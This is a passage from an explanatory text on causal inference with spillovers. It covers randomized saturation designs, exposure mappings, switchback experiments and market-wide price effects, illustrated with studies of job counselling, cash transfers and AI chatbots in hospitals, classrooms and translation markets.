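Comparing users with pure controls gives Y(1,p) − Y(0,0), which combines the benefit of having AI with the effect of other people having it. Comparing non-users in the same towns with pure controls gives Y(0,p) − Y(0,0), the spillover effect on people without AI. The difference between users and non-users within a town is the direct contrast, the gain that would be measured in an ordinary trial. It is 8.0, 6.7 or 5.7 points, depending on the saturation.

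The last column is the total causal effect, the average change for everyone in the group, treated or not:

total causal effect = p × [Y(1,p) − Y(0,0)] + (1−p) × [Y(0,p) − Y(0,0)]

At 25 per cent saturation this is 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 2 = 0. Baird and colleagues argue that policymakers should rely on this figure. When p is 1, everyone is treated and the formula reduces to Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), the global treatment effect. Fully treated groups therefore let researchers measure the effect of universal use without extrapolating from partial use.

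Researchers can also estimate slopes, which show how fast outcomes change as saturation rises. For treated people, the slope between saturations p and p′ is [Y(1,p′) − Y(1,p)] / (p′ − p). Between 25 and 75 per cent, users' chance of a job falls from 16.0 to 11.4 per cent, or by about 0.9 points for each additional tenth of the town that adopts AI. Non-users' chance falls by about half as much. Slopes don't require pure controls, which helps if some people had the treatment before the experiment began. In that case, researchers can measure effects only relative to the starting share.

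With these comparisons, both brackets in the earlier formula for the bias become measurable. Pure controls supply Y(0,0), and fully treated groups supply Y(1,1).

### Two familiar designs as special cases

If every group has the same saturation, the design becomes ordinary individual randomization within groups. It measures only the direct contrast at that saturation, because there are no groups with a different saturation to compare.

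If every group has a saturation of either 0 or 100 per cent, the design becomes whole-group randomization. This measures the global treatment effect, but no group contains both treated and untreated people, so researchers can't separate the effect of a person's own treatment from spillovers. Among the job applicants, they would find an effect of zero and couldn't tell whether the chatbot was useless or helped each user at a rival's expense. They would also learn nothing about a town where half the applicants use it.

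A common compromise is to leave some groups untreated and treat the same share of people, often half, in each of the others. Researchers can then estimate the spillover at that saturation by comparing untreated people in the partly treated groups with people in the untreated groups, but they can't tell how it would differ at other saturations.

Leaving out the pure controls limits which effects a trial can measure. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2022) uses the example of an Indian health-insurance experiment that offered enrolment to 90 per cent of households in 285 villages, 70 per cent in 88 and 50 per cent in 63. The researchers could test whether wider enrolment overcrowded local hospitals as the share of households offered it rose from 50 to 90 per cent. They could not measure the effect of going from no offers to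 50 per cent, because every village received some offers.

### Groups have to be separate

The design depends on partial interference, the assumption that spillovers occur only within groups. If applicants with AI also win jobs in a neighbouring town that the researchers left untreated, the pure controls there lose out on jobs too. They then no longer show what happens without AI, and the measured displacement is too small. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing large groups that are far apart, but people who interact online or across a whole country may not form separate groups, in which case other methods are necessary.

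The usual analysis also relies on the earlier assumption that only the share of treated people matters. Jiang and colleagues point out that without this assumption, estimates of the average effects remain unbiased, but researchers have no valid way to calculate the estimates' margin of error.

### Assigned and true saturation

The share that researchers treat in their sample is the assigned saturation. The true saturation is the share of treated people among everyone who can affect the outcome. If the sample is only part of the market, then

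true saturation = assigned saturation × sample's share of the market

Treating half of a sample that makes up 2 per cent of a market therefore treats 1 per cent of the market. Suppose that treating everyone else in the market would lower an untreated person's outcome by 10 percentage points, and that this loss grows in proportion to the share treated. In this trial the loss would be 0.1 points, far too small to detect. Even an assigned saturation of 100 per cent would show only what happens when 2 per cent of the market has the treatment.

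Such dilution is common. Baird and colleagues mention an infrastructure programme for which only 3 per cent of neighbourhoods were eligible. If the sample's share is the same in every group, researchers can rescale the saturations. If the share varies, for instance because university towns have more eligible graduates, the true saturation is no longer random. Researchers can then use the assigned saturation as an instrument, which means using only the variation in true saturation that the random assignment caused.

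### What measuring spillovers costs

Every additional comparison divides the same groups more finely, which makes the estimates less precise. The loss of precision depends on the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. When ρ is 0, people in the same group are no more alike than people in different groups. When ρ is 1, people in the same group with the same treatment all have the same outcome, so surveying more than one of them adds no information.

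Baird and colleagues consider C groups of n people each, with a total variance of outcomes v. A share ψ of the groups are pure controls, and a share f(p) have saturation p. The standard error of the difference between treated people at saturation p and pure controls is

√{ (v/nC) × [ nρ(1/f(p) + 1/ψ) + (1−ρ)(1/(p f(p)) + 1/ψ) ] }

The part multiplied by nρ depends on the number of groups, and the part multiplied by 1−ρ on the number of people. For untreated people in treated groups, 1−p replaces the p in front of f(p). The standard error of the slope for treated people is

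1/(p′−p) × √{ (v/nC) × [ nρ(1/f(p) + 1/f(p′)) + (1−ρ)(1/(p f(p)) + 1/(p′ f(p′))) ] }

Saturations that are close together give an imprecise estimate of the slope because p′−p is small. Moving them towards 0 and 100 per cent improves precision until too few people are treated at the lower saturation or untreated at the higher one.

Researchers often average the effect over all the treated groups to gain precision. Let μ be the share of all people who are treated and h the variance of the saturation among treated groups. The standard error of the averaged effect on treated people is then

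√{ (v/nC) × [ nρ(1/(ψ(1−ψ)) + (1−ψ)h/μ²) + (1−ρ)(1/μ + 1/ψ) ] }

This version assumes the effects are the same at every positive saturation. Even then, using several saturations makes the average less precise, because h is greater than zero.

For a comparison of designs, take 100 groups of ten people, an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1 and a variance of 1. If half the groups are fully treated and half untreated, n × ρ is 1 and the brackets each come to 4, so the standard error is √[(4 + 0.9 × 4)/1000], or 0.087 standard deviations. Baird and colleagues give the following figures for this and three other designs, with effects averaged over the positive saturations:

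| Share of groups at each saturation | Effect on treated | Spillover on untreated | Slope, treated | Slope, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% at 0, 50% at 100% | 0.087 | – | – | – |
| 45% at 0, 55% at 50% | 0.097 | 0.097 | – | – |
| 28% at 0, 33% at 21%, 39% at 88% | 0.104 | 0.109 | 0.217 | 0.192 |
| 20% each at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | 0.113 | 0.120 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

Going from whole-group randomization to five equal shares raises the standard error of the effect on treated people from 0.087 to 0.113. Recovering that precision would take about 168 groups instead of 100. The slopes are much less precise than the averages. By the usual standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), an effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to be detected reliably. The design with five equal shares would therefore reliably detect a slope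 only if going from no treatment to universal treatment changed outcomes by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is very large for most social programmes.

Under the same assumptions, treating half the people in every group would estimate the direct contrast with a standard error of 0.060, because differences between groups cancel out. This is the most precise of these experiments, but the only one that cannot measure the effect of universal use.

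Some of the lost precision is avoidable. An earlier cash-transfer experiment in Malawi left 55 per cent of the groups untreated and put 15 per cent at each of three positive saturations. With the same 100 groups of ten, moving some of the untreated and fully treated groups to the middle saturations would have cut the standard error for spillovers on untreated people from 0.115 to 0.106, without making the estimate for treated people less precise.

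### Tests for experiments with few groups

Researchers usually analyse these experiments with a regression that allows for similarities within groups, but its significance tests can mislead when there are only a few groups at each saturation. Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026) developed tests that stay valid in small experiments in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*. A randomization test simulates the random assignment many times and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the one observed.

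With spillovers, researchers can't test a hypothesis by simply repeating the whole random draw. Suppose they want to test whether untreated people do equally well at 20 and at 60 per cent saturation. A new draw would assign treatment to some people who were untreated in the actual trial. The hypothesis is only about untreated people, so researchers can't use it to work out how those people would have done with the treatment.

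Liu and colleagues avoid this by fixing a set of untreated people and exchanging only the saturations of their groups. Their example has four groups of five people, two with a saturation of 60 per cent and two with 20 per cent. They pick two untreated people from every group, so that the number picked doesn't depend on the group's saturation. There are six ways to choose which two groups count as the 60 per cent groups. If the real arrangement gives the largest difference of the six, the p-value is 1/6, so four groups can't give a result that is significant at the 5 per cent level, however large the spillover. With three groups at each saturation there are 20 arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, which is just low enough.

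Liu and colleagues tried the method on simulated data modelled on the Malawi experiment, with 14 untreated areas and nine at each positive saturation. When they simulated outcomes without spillovers, a test at the 5 per cent level should have wrongly detected spillovers in 5 per cent of runs. The usual regression did so in 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the outcome, and the new test in about 5 per cent. On the real data, none of their tests on untreated girls' schooling, literacy, marriage or pregnancy was significant at the 5 per cent level, but they caution that this does not establish that there were no spillovers.

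### Job counselling in 235 French labour markets

The best-known use of the design tested whether helping some jobseekers harms others. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) studied a French programme for people under 30 with at least a two-year degree who had been out of stable work for six months or more. Private agencies gave each participant a dedicated caseworker, who was supposed to meet her every week. An agency could earn up to 2,100 euros per person, but it received most of that only if she found a job lasting at least six months and was still employed six months later.

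The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned one area to each of the shares 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. Every month from September 2007, they randomly selected that share of the area's newly eligible jobseekers, and the agencies invited those people to join the programme. Only 35 per cent did, and nobody in the control group got in. Many people on the official lists already had work, and the main analysis covers the 11,806 survey respondents who did not report having a job at the start.

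After eight months, people the agencies had invited were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than uninvited people in the same areas (standard error 1.2). This difference would have been the estimated benefit of the programme in an ordinary trial. But the uninvited people were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than jobseekers in the areas without the programme, 37.6 per cent of whom had one. The invited people were only 0.3 points more likely to have a long-term job than these pure controls (standard error 1.1). Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from the comparison group's losses.

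The displacement estimate of 2.1 points is imprecise. Its standard error is 1.3, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 0.4. The estimates for separate saturations are less precise still:

| Share invited | Invited minus uninvited in the same areas | Uninvited minus pure controls | Invited minus pure controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +2.4 (2.1) | −1.2 (1.5) | +1.2 |
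| 50% | −0.5 (2.2) | −2.6 (1.8) | −3.1 |
| 75% | +3.9 (2.8) | −3.9 (2.5) | 0.0 |
| 100% | – | – | +2.0 (1.4) |

The figures are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets where the paper reports them. Uninvited people's estimated losses grow steadily with the share invited, as expected if there is displacement, but the estimates are also statistically compatible with a constant loss or no loss.

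Dilution is one reason for this. On average, only 19 per cent of young jobseekers were eligible, so raising the share of eligible jobseekers invited from 25 to 75 per cent raised the share of all young jobseekers invited by only 9.5 points. Because most people declined, the share who got counselling rose by only three or four points. With such small differences, even severe competition for jobs would be hard to detect.

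### Where the displacement was strongest, and how long the gains lasted

Displacement was strongest in weak labour markets. Crépon and colleagues had predicted this from a model in which employers don't create enough new jobs to absorb everyone who searches more effectively. When vacancies are scarce, counselling mostly helps its clients get jobs that other people would have taken. In areas with above-median unemployment, uninvited people who entered the experiment between April and July 2008, and so were looking for work as the recession began, were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than pure controls (standard error 3.0). In the other areas and periods, uninvited people were 0.9 points less likely to have one (standard error 1.4). The difference between the two estimates is borderline significant.

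The researchers also expected more displacement in occupations where eligible graduates made up more of the competition. In these occupations, the loss was 4.0 points for fixed-term contracts of at least six months, compared with 1.3 in the whole sample, but only 0.5 points for all long-term jobs. Displacement was also larger for men (4.3 points) than for women (1.0), which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. These patterns are weaker evidence than the result for weak labour markets.

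The gains didn't last. After 12 months, invited people were one percentage point more likely to have a long-term job than uninvited people in the same areas, and after 20 months they were 1.4 points less likely. Neither difference is statistically significant. The programme seems to have helped some people find work a few months sooner, while others took longer.

These results make the programme look like worse value for money. Comparing people within the same areas, and adjusting for the many who declined to take part, Crépon and colleagues estimate that 57 of every 1,000 participants had a long-term job after eight months because of the programme. At an extra cost of 585 euros per participant, 100,000 euros would then produce 9.7 jobs. Compared with pure controls, only 36 of every 1,000 participants gained a job. For every 1,000 participants there were also about 2,300 non-participants,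 whose chance of having a long-term job fell by 2.1 percentage points, or about 48 jobs in total. Together these estimates imply a net loss of 12 jobs per 1,000 participants, but the researchers warn against taking the negative total seriously because it is well within the margin of error of zero.

Low take-up also lowered the programme's estimated effect on the people it invited, because those who declined got no counselling but still faced stronger competition from those who accepted. Halving the estimate from a trial with nearly full participation would therefore be the wrong way to predict the effect of a programme that half the people would decline, because it would ignore the losses of those who decline.

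The experiment's closest estimate of a global treatment effect is more favourable than its headline result. Eligible jobseekers in areas where the agencies invited all of them were 2.0 percentage points more likely than pure controls to have a long-term job (standard error 1.4). For fixed-term contracts of at least six months, the gain was 2.5 points and statistically significant. But some of these jobs may have come at the expense of ineligible jobseekers, who made up about four-fifths of young jobseekers and on whom Crépon and colleagues had no data.

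## How are spillovers measured when people are not in separate groups?

A randomized saturation design needs separate groups, but students have friends at other schools and villagers shop in the next village. Researchers then have to define each person's exposure to the treatment by her own contacts or location.

### Exposure mapping on a network of four

An exposure mapping is a rule that reduces everyone's treatment to the few facts assumed to matter for one person, such as whether she has the AI and whether any of her friends do. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) builds a general method on this idea. Researchers first choose the exposures. They then use the design of the treatment lottery to calculate how likely each person was to have each exposure. Finally, they average the outcomes of the people who had a given exposure, weighting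 each outcome by the inverse of that person's probability of having it.

The weights are necessary because people can differ in their chance of exposure even when a lottery gives everyone the same chance of treatment. Someone with many friends is more likely to have a friend with AI, so an unweighted comparison of people with and without such friends also compares people who have many friends with people who have few.

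Suppose four students form a chain of friendships. Ana is friends with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Dev. A lottery gives one of them a chatbot, so each student has the chatbot, has a friend with it, or has neither. Having a friend with the chatbot adds 10 marks to a student's score, but Ben and Cara are already better students than Ana and Dev.

| Student | Chance of having the chatbot | Chance that a friend has it | Chance of neither | Mark with neither | Mark if a friend has it |
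|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 40 | 50 |
| Ben | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 60 | 70 |
| Cara | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 60 | 70 |
| Dev | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 40 | 50 |

If Ana wins, Ben scores 70 with her help, while Cara and Dev average 50 without any. If Ben wins, Ana and Cara average 60 with Ben's help, while Dev scores 40 without any. The other two cases mirror these, so the plain comparison always gives a spillover of 20 marks, twice the true figure.

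The weighted estimate of the average outcome under an exposure d is

average(d) = (1/N) × sum of Yᵢ/πᵢ(d) over the people whose exposure was d

where N is the number of people, Yᵢ is person i's outcome and πᵢ(d) is her probability of exposure d. If Ana wins, the estimate for students with a helpful friend is (70 ÷ ½)/4 = 35, and the estimate for students with neither is (60 ÷ ¼ + 40 ÷ ½)/4 = 80, a difference of −45. If Ben wins, the two estimates are 85 and 20, a difference of +65. Over the four possible draws the differences average exactly 10, the true spillover.

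The method is therefore right on average but useless for a single draw with four people. Aronow and Samii also offer a ratio version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. In the example, it gives 16.7 marks whoever wins. This version is much steadier but no longer right on average, though the bias shrinks in larger samples.

In a real network, researchers simulate the lottery thousands of times and count how often each person gets each exposure. Everyone in the analysis needs some chance of every exposure. A student without friends can never have a friend with the chatbot, so her data cannot help estimate that spillover.

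Aronow and Samii applied the method to an anti-conflict programme in American middle schools. They could separate the effects of taking part, having a friend who took part, and merely attending a school that hosted the programme.

Universal use is harder to study this way, because it requires people who have AI and whose friends all have it too. If a coin toss decides who gets AI, someone with ten friends has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being in that position. Few people will be, and each of them will carry a very large weight in the estimate. Researchers can raise the chance by assigning clusters of friends together, but in large networks many connections run between clusters. In *Regression adjustments for estimating the global treatment effect in experiments with interference*, Chin reports that the best clustering in one LinkedIn experiment kept only 36 per cent of connections within clusters.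 Chin instead fits a model of how outcomes vary with, for example, the share of a person's friends who have the treatment, and uses it to predict everyone's outcome with that share set to 0 and to 100 per cent. This makes better use of an ordinary trial, but hardly anyone in such a trial is near either extreme, so the answer depends heavily on the model.

### When the mapping is false

Inverse weights correct for unequal probabilities of exposure, but not for a badly chosen definition of exposure. Suppose the students' tips travel one step further, so that a friend of a friend of the winner gains 4 marks. The mapping still counts that student as having neither the chatbot nor a friend with it. The estimated average for students with neither rises from 50 to 53, and the estimated spillover from a friend falls from 10 to 7. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise without removing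 the bias. If the distant effect were a loss of 4 marks instead, the estimate would be too high, at 13.

Chains of spillovers are common when people react to what others achieve, and not only to the tools others have. A freelancer who finishes jobs faster with AI may cut her price, a rival without AI may match it, and the rival's own competitors may follow. In *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium*, Menzel (2025) shows that in these cases a person's outcome generally depends on more than the treatment of people near her, even if everyone reacts only to near neighbours.

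Some newer methods need fewer assumptions. Menzel defines average responses that a single experiment can estimate with very little knowledge of who affects whom. *A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference* (He and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) analyses two-stage experiments without an exposure mapping and allows spillovers between clusters. But Menzel's average responses generally depend on how the experimenters distributed the treatment, so one measured when a tenth of people have AI may not hold when everyone has it.

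### Cash transfers in 653 Kenyan villages

When spillovers travel through local trade, researchers can use distance in place of a map of contacts. The fullest example is *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022). The charity GiveDirectly, which one of the researchers co-founded, gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural western Kenya. In the peak 12 months, the transfers equalled about 16 per cent of annual local GDP in the villages that received them.

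The researchers randomized at two levels. They grouped the 653 villages into 68 areas and randomly assigned 33 areas to high saturation and 35 to low saturation. GiveDirectly then worked in a randomly chosen two-thirds of the villages in high-saturation areas and one-third of those in low-saturation areas. In those villages, every household with a thatched roof, about a third of all households, got the money.

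An analysis by area would have assumed that spillovers stop at administrative borders, which people cross all the time to shop and work. The average household lived within 2 km of seven other villages. Egger and colleagues therefore drew rings around each village and added up the money per head that went to other villages within 2 km, between 2 and 4 km, and so on. For households that were eligible for the transfer, they estimated

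outcome = α + β × (own village's money) + β₁ × (money within 2 km) + β₂ × (money at 2–4 km) + …

To get the total effect on recipients, the researchers multiplied each coefficient by the average amount of money in that place and added the results. For non-recipients they used similar rings, but included the household's own village in the innermost one. Poorer places had more eligible households and therefore received more money. To remove this non-random variation, the researchers used the random assignment as an instrument. They did not know in advance how far spillovers would reach, so they tried outer limits of up to 20 km and used a statistical criterion to select one. For almost every outcome, the selected limit was 2 km.

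About eighteen months after the transfers began, households that got nothing were consuming 13 per cent more per year than they would have without the programme. Recipients' gain was roughly the same size by then, although it had probably been larger soon after they got the money. A trial that compared recipients with nearby non-recipients would therefore have found little benefit, even though the programme had raised both groups' consumption. In the earlier formula for the bias, the change for untreated people, Y(0,p) − Y(0,0), is large and positive in this case.

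Recipients had spent money at local businesses, whose revenues rose, and non-recipients earned more in wages. Higher prices could have cancelled these gains, so the researchers collected monthly prices for 70 products in 61 markets. Average inflation from the programme was 0.1 per cent, and it stayed below 1 per cent even when transfers peaked. Egger and colleagues estimate a multiplier of 2.5, which means each dollar transferred raised total local income by about $2.50. They tentatively suggest that this happened because businesses had spare capacity. The owner of a typical shop or workshop worked there alone, and the average non-farm business served 1.9 customers an hour, so it could serve more without hiring anyone.

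If every transfer helped every household in the region a little, wherever it lived, the ring method would miss this shared gain because there would be no unaffected households to compare with. Since the measured spillovers mostly had the same sign as the direct effects, the researchers think any remaining bias makes their estimates too low.

The experiment also held the national economy fixed. The money came from foreign donors and amounted to less than 0.1 per cent of Kenya's GDP, so nobody paid higher taxes for it and the exchange rate didn't move. A national programme could change both taxes and the exchange rate.

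Studies of cash transfers do not always find such wide effects. *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness of a USAID Workforce* (2020) also tested whether outcomes varied with the share of a village that received help, and found no spillovers on its primary outcomes. A test based on each village's own share can miss gains that spread across village borders, as much of the Kenyan effect did.

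### Switching a whole market on and off

When everyone in a market affects everyone else, researchers cannot use an exposure mapping to find an unaffected comparison group. They can instead compare the same market at different times with a switchback experiment, which *Network Interference Heterogeneity* (2023) describes as randomizing across time and not across individuals. For example, a recruitment site might toss a coin each week to decide whether all its applicants get an AI assistant or none do. Because everyone in the market has the same treatment at any one time, the experiment directly compares universal use with no use.

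Carry-over from one week to the next biases the comparison. Suppose the assistant helps applicants fill 10 more vacancies in the week it is on, but 4 of those would otherwise have been filled the following week. Left on permanently, it adds 6 a week. If a coin toss decides each week whether the assistant is on, "on" and "off" weeks are equally likely to follow an "on" week, so the loss of 4 lowers both averages equally and cancels out. The measured gain is therefore 10. If the site strictly alternates on and off, the error is larger, because the loss falls only in "off" weeks and the measured gain rises to 14.

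Longer periods help. If the site keeps each setting for two weeks and discards the first week's data, it gets the right answer of 6. But longer periods mean fewer comparisons, and some effects of AI take more than a week or two to appear or fade. Recruiters who have learned to distrust polished letters will still distrust them when the assistant is off, and universities can't change what they teach in two weeks. Switchbacks therefore suit fast-moving markets such as taxi rides much better than slow changes in institutions.

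### Stronger signals from the same number of people

Spillover estimates are often imprecise, partly because a simple lottery gives most people similar exposures. If each person has ten friends and a coin toss decides whether each friend gets AI, about half of a person's friends will usually have it. Randomizing whole circles of friends together makes that share range from none to all, which can raise the variance of exposure tenfold. But friends in the same circle then have the same exposure and may also share other influences, such as a good teacher or a local recession, so the experiment contains fewer independent comparisons.

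*Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (Borusyak, Hull and Munro, 2026) calculates the best compromise between strong exposure and well-dispersed exposure. Researchers specify roughly how much they worry about such shared influences, and the method finds the lottery and estimator that perform best in the worst case they allow. The estimator takes each person's exposure and subtracts the amount she could have expected from the lottery. This leaves only the part due to chance, which deals with the problem in the example of Ben and Cara above.

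Borusyak and colleagues tried this on simulated experiments built from three real ones, including the Kenyan cash transfers. It cut standard errors by roughly 17 to 48 per cent, equivalent to enlarging the sample by 44 to 266 per cent. In the Kenyan setting, the improvement was over a saturation design rather than a simple lottery. The method assumes that researchers know at least approximately who is connected to whom, and its main version also assumes that each additional treated contact has the same effect. The AI commuters on two roads would violate the second assumption, because journeys got shorter with a few warnings but longer with many.

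### Did doctors treat other patients differently?

Few trials of AI have been designed to look for spillovers. One exception is a month-long experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, reported in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Patients who booked online could get a chatbot that discussed their symptoms before the visit. The researchers assigned 117 of 179 doctors to an exposed group, then gave the chatbot to a random half of those doctors' patients and to none of the other 62 doctors' patients. In effect, each doctor's patients formed a group with a saturation of either 50 per cent or zero.

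The chatbot nearly always attached warnings when it mentioned antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, and it freely recommended diagnostic tests. Doctors' decisions shifted the same way. Patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription than other patients of the same doctor, and 2.7 points more likely to get a test. Across all these visits, 87 per cent ended with a prescription.

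If doctors had learned from these encounters to prescribe less in general, their other patients would also have got fewer prescriptions. The researchers compared 5,838 visits that patients without access made to exposed doctors with 6,010 visits to unexposed doctors, and found no significant differences in prescriptions, tests or return visits. The exposed doctors also did not practise differently after the month ended.

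Chen and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's effects don't spread to other patients through changes in doctors' practice. That is reasonable for this trial, but exposure was much lower than 50 per cent because only 17 per cent of the patients offered the chatbot used it. They made up 998 of the 11,666 visits to exposed doctors, or eight or nine per doctor over the month. A doctor who didn't change her habits for so few patients might well do so if nearly all her patients arrived with AI advice.

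A rough calculation from the sample sizes puts the margin of error on the difference in prescribing at about 1.1 percentage points, even if visits to the same doctor were statistically independent. The trial could therefore have missed a spillover of that size. If spillovers grew in proportion to use, a 1.1-point shift at 8.6 per cent use would become 13 points at universal use, nearly three times the measured effect of access. So the trial rules out large spillovers at low use but provides little evidence about high use.

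Two other kinds of spillover would not show up. Unexposed doctors may have picked up new habits from exposed colleagues, and comparing the two groups would miss any change they shared. Chen and colleagues think this unlikely, because doctors saw patients in separate rooms and the unexposed doctors' prescribing stayed stable. Effects on the whole hospital would also cancel out in the comparison. Actually using the chatbot raised the chance of a test by an estimated 16 percentage points, from an average of 23 per cent. If all patients responded like that, laboratory queues might get longer for everyone.

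### Sharing a chatbot's messages with classmates

*Examining the Relationship Between Randomization Strategies and Contamination in Higher Education Interventions* (Mata, Meyer and Page, 2026) studied a chatbot that texted chemistry students at Georgia State University about three times a week with reminders, tips and quizzes. The study compared assigning the chatbot to individual students, so that users and non-users shared a laboratory class, with assigning it to whole laboratory classes of about 25. It tried each method in one lecture course of about 200 students. Any control student who asked for the chatbot could have it.

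Nobody asked under either method, or when the researchers repeated student-by-student assignment in three more lecture courses. The control group thus had no contamination that the university could record, but there may still have been spillover. In a survey of one course, 17 of the students with the chatbot, or 30 per cent of those who responded, said they had shared its messages or the information in them with classmates. Only one control student reported receiving any. Students may have passed on information without saying where it came from, and some of the recipients may have had the chatbot themselves.

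Mata and colleagues still recommend assigning students individually, because of statistical power. With 1,600 students, they calculate that individual assignment could reliably detect an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, and assignment by laboratory class only one of 0.25. If a share c of the control group gets the full benefit through classmates, the difference between the groups shrinks to 1 − c of its true size, and the smallest detectable effect under individual assignment rises to

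0.13 / (1 − c)

At c = 0.3 this is 0.19, still better than 0.25. Assignment by class becomes preferable only when c exceeds 0.48.

This calculation shows which design is more likely to detect that the chatbot works, but not which estimates its effect more accurately. At c = 0.3, the estimate from individual assignment would average only 70 per cent of the true effect, however many students took part. The formula also assumes that classmates can only benefit. The chatbot directed students to a tutoring centre, and if the centre filled up, control students would be worse off and the trial would overstate the benefit. The survey does not show which happened, because its questions covered what students had shared, not how their classmates' marks changed. The researchers are still analysing the chatbot's effect on grades.

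## How can trial results be corrected for changes in prices and markets?

Experiments that measure spillovers through groups, networks or distance need some people whom the treatment barely reaches, but a change in a national price reaches everyone. If AI makes translation cheaper across a country, translators in untreated towns must accept the lower price too, so a comparison between towns does not measure the fall in price. Economists correct trial results for such changes by adding information about how buyers, workers and firms respond to them.

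### The same trial result with opposite effects on earnings

Suppose clients pay translators by the page, and AI lets each translator finish 20 per cent more pages in the same hours. In a small trial, translators with AI earn 20 per cent more than those without it, because a few extra pages don't affect the price.

If every translator adopts AI, there are 20 per cent more pages to sell, and the price has to fall until clients buy them all. The size of the fall depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If ε is the same at every price, the price changes by a factor of 1.2^(−1/ε), and each translator's earnings change by a factor of

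1.2 × 1.2^(−1/ε) = 1.2^(1 − 1/ε)

With a demand elasticity of 0.5, clients have little use for extra translations, so the price falls by 31 per cent and translators earn 17 per cent less than before AI. With an elasticity of 2, the price falls by only 9 per cent and earnings rise by about 9.5 per cent. The small trial would show a gain of 20 per cent in both cases.

The effect on clients matters as well as earnings. Clients gain because they pay less for the pages they already bought and can afford some new ones. The last three columns of the table give each change as a percentage of what clients originally spent on translation.

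| Elasticity of demand | Price | Pages | Translators' earnings | Clients' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −30.6% | +20% | −16.7 | +33.3 | +16.7 |
| 1 | −16.7% | +20% | 0 | +18.2 | +18.2 |
| 2 | −8.7% | +20% | +9.5 | +9.5 | +19.1 |

A trial that counted pages would therefore correctly estimate the effect of universal use at any elasticity, but one that recorded earnings could get even the sign wrong. The total gain is positive in every row, but when demand is inelastic (an elasticity below 1), clients gain more than the total and workers lose.

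These figures are based on the number of translators staying the same. Over several years, people can retrain, and students can choose other courses. If translators leave or join the profession until each one earns what she did before AI, the profession shrinks by 9 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5 and grows by 20 per cent with an elasticity of 2. A month-long trial can't detect either change.

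### Why treating whole towns may not help

A randomized saturation design would measure the fall in price if each town had its own market for translation. But if translators sell to clients nationwide, the price is the same in every town. Translators in a fully treated town then earn 20 per cent more than translators in an untreated one, just as in the small trial. Treating more towns lowers the price everywhere, so the gap stays the same. The same problem arises when firms open or close across the country, or when students respond to national wages. Menzel gives examples of market-wide effects that researchers cannot identify from a single experiment, whatever estimator they use.

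In *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, Minton and Mulligan (2024) discuss a similar problem in research on cigarette taxes. Early studies compared American states that had raised the tax with states that had not, and found that an extra dollar of tax raised the retail price by about a dollar. But manufacturers may set one wholesale price for the whole country. If they raise it in response to one state's tax, smokers in the comparison states pay more too, and the studies understate how much a national tax would raise prices.

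### What the gap between users and non-users cannot show

Minton and Mulligan argue more generally that in a market without frictions, the difference between treated and untreated people contains no information about what they call the scale effect, which is the effect on treated people of treating the entire market. When treated and untreated people start out alike, the scale effect is the global treatment effect.

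Their argument comes from the theory of demand. Comparing treated and untreated sellers shows how readily buyers switch from one to the other, but the scale effect depends on how readily buyers switch between the whole market and everything outside it. For translators, the comparison shows whether clients will leave a translator without AI for one who has it, while the scale effect depends on whether cheaper translation leads clients to translate documents they would otherwise have left alone. Clients could be very willing to switch translators but unwilling to have more documents translated.

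A bigger experiment doesn't correct for price changes, because the percentage gap in earnings between users and non-users is the same whatever share of translators gets AI and whatever the elasticity of demand. For example, if half of all translators get AI and the elasticity is 0.5, the price falls by 17.4 per cent. Users then earn 0.8 per cent less than before AI and non-users earn 17.4 per cent less, but users still earn 20 per cent more than non-users.

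It would be a mistake to conclude that the trial is useless. It measures the productivity gain of 20 per cent, which goes into the formula for the global effect, and what remains unknown is the elasticity. Minton and Mulligan themselves say that they don't want to discourage such comparisons. They also show how researchers can recover the scale effect when some people are partly or wholly outside the market. Their formula is

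effect on users = λ × scale effect + (1 − λ) × users' advantage over non-users

where λ is usually close to the share of the market that is treated. Suppose researchers also have data on translators in a separate market without AI. They can then see that users in the half-treated market have lost 0.8 per cent, although they earn 20 per cent more than their neighbours. Putting both figures into the formula, in logarithms, gives a scale effect of −18 per cent, close to the true −17. But recovering the scale effect requires dividing by λ. If only 1 per cent of the market had AI, an error of one percentage point in the effect on users would become an error of about 100 points.

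Researchers can also get the missing information by comparing prices at different distances. Imagine shops evenly spaced around a ring road, each of which sets its price by giving equal weight to its own costs and its two neighbours' average price. If one shop's costs rise by £1, it raises its price by about 58p and each neighbour raises its price by about 15p. The shop's price therefore rises about 42p more than its neighbours' prices and 58p more than prices on the far side of the ring. These two gaps add up to £1, which is how much prices would rise if every shop's costs rose by £1. Simple addition works only because the shops give equal weight to costs and neighbours' prices. With a different weight, researchers would have to multiply the gap between neighbours by some factor before adding, so they need to know how strongly the shops respond to each other.

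### Modelling the whole economy

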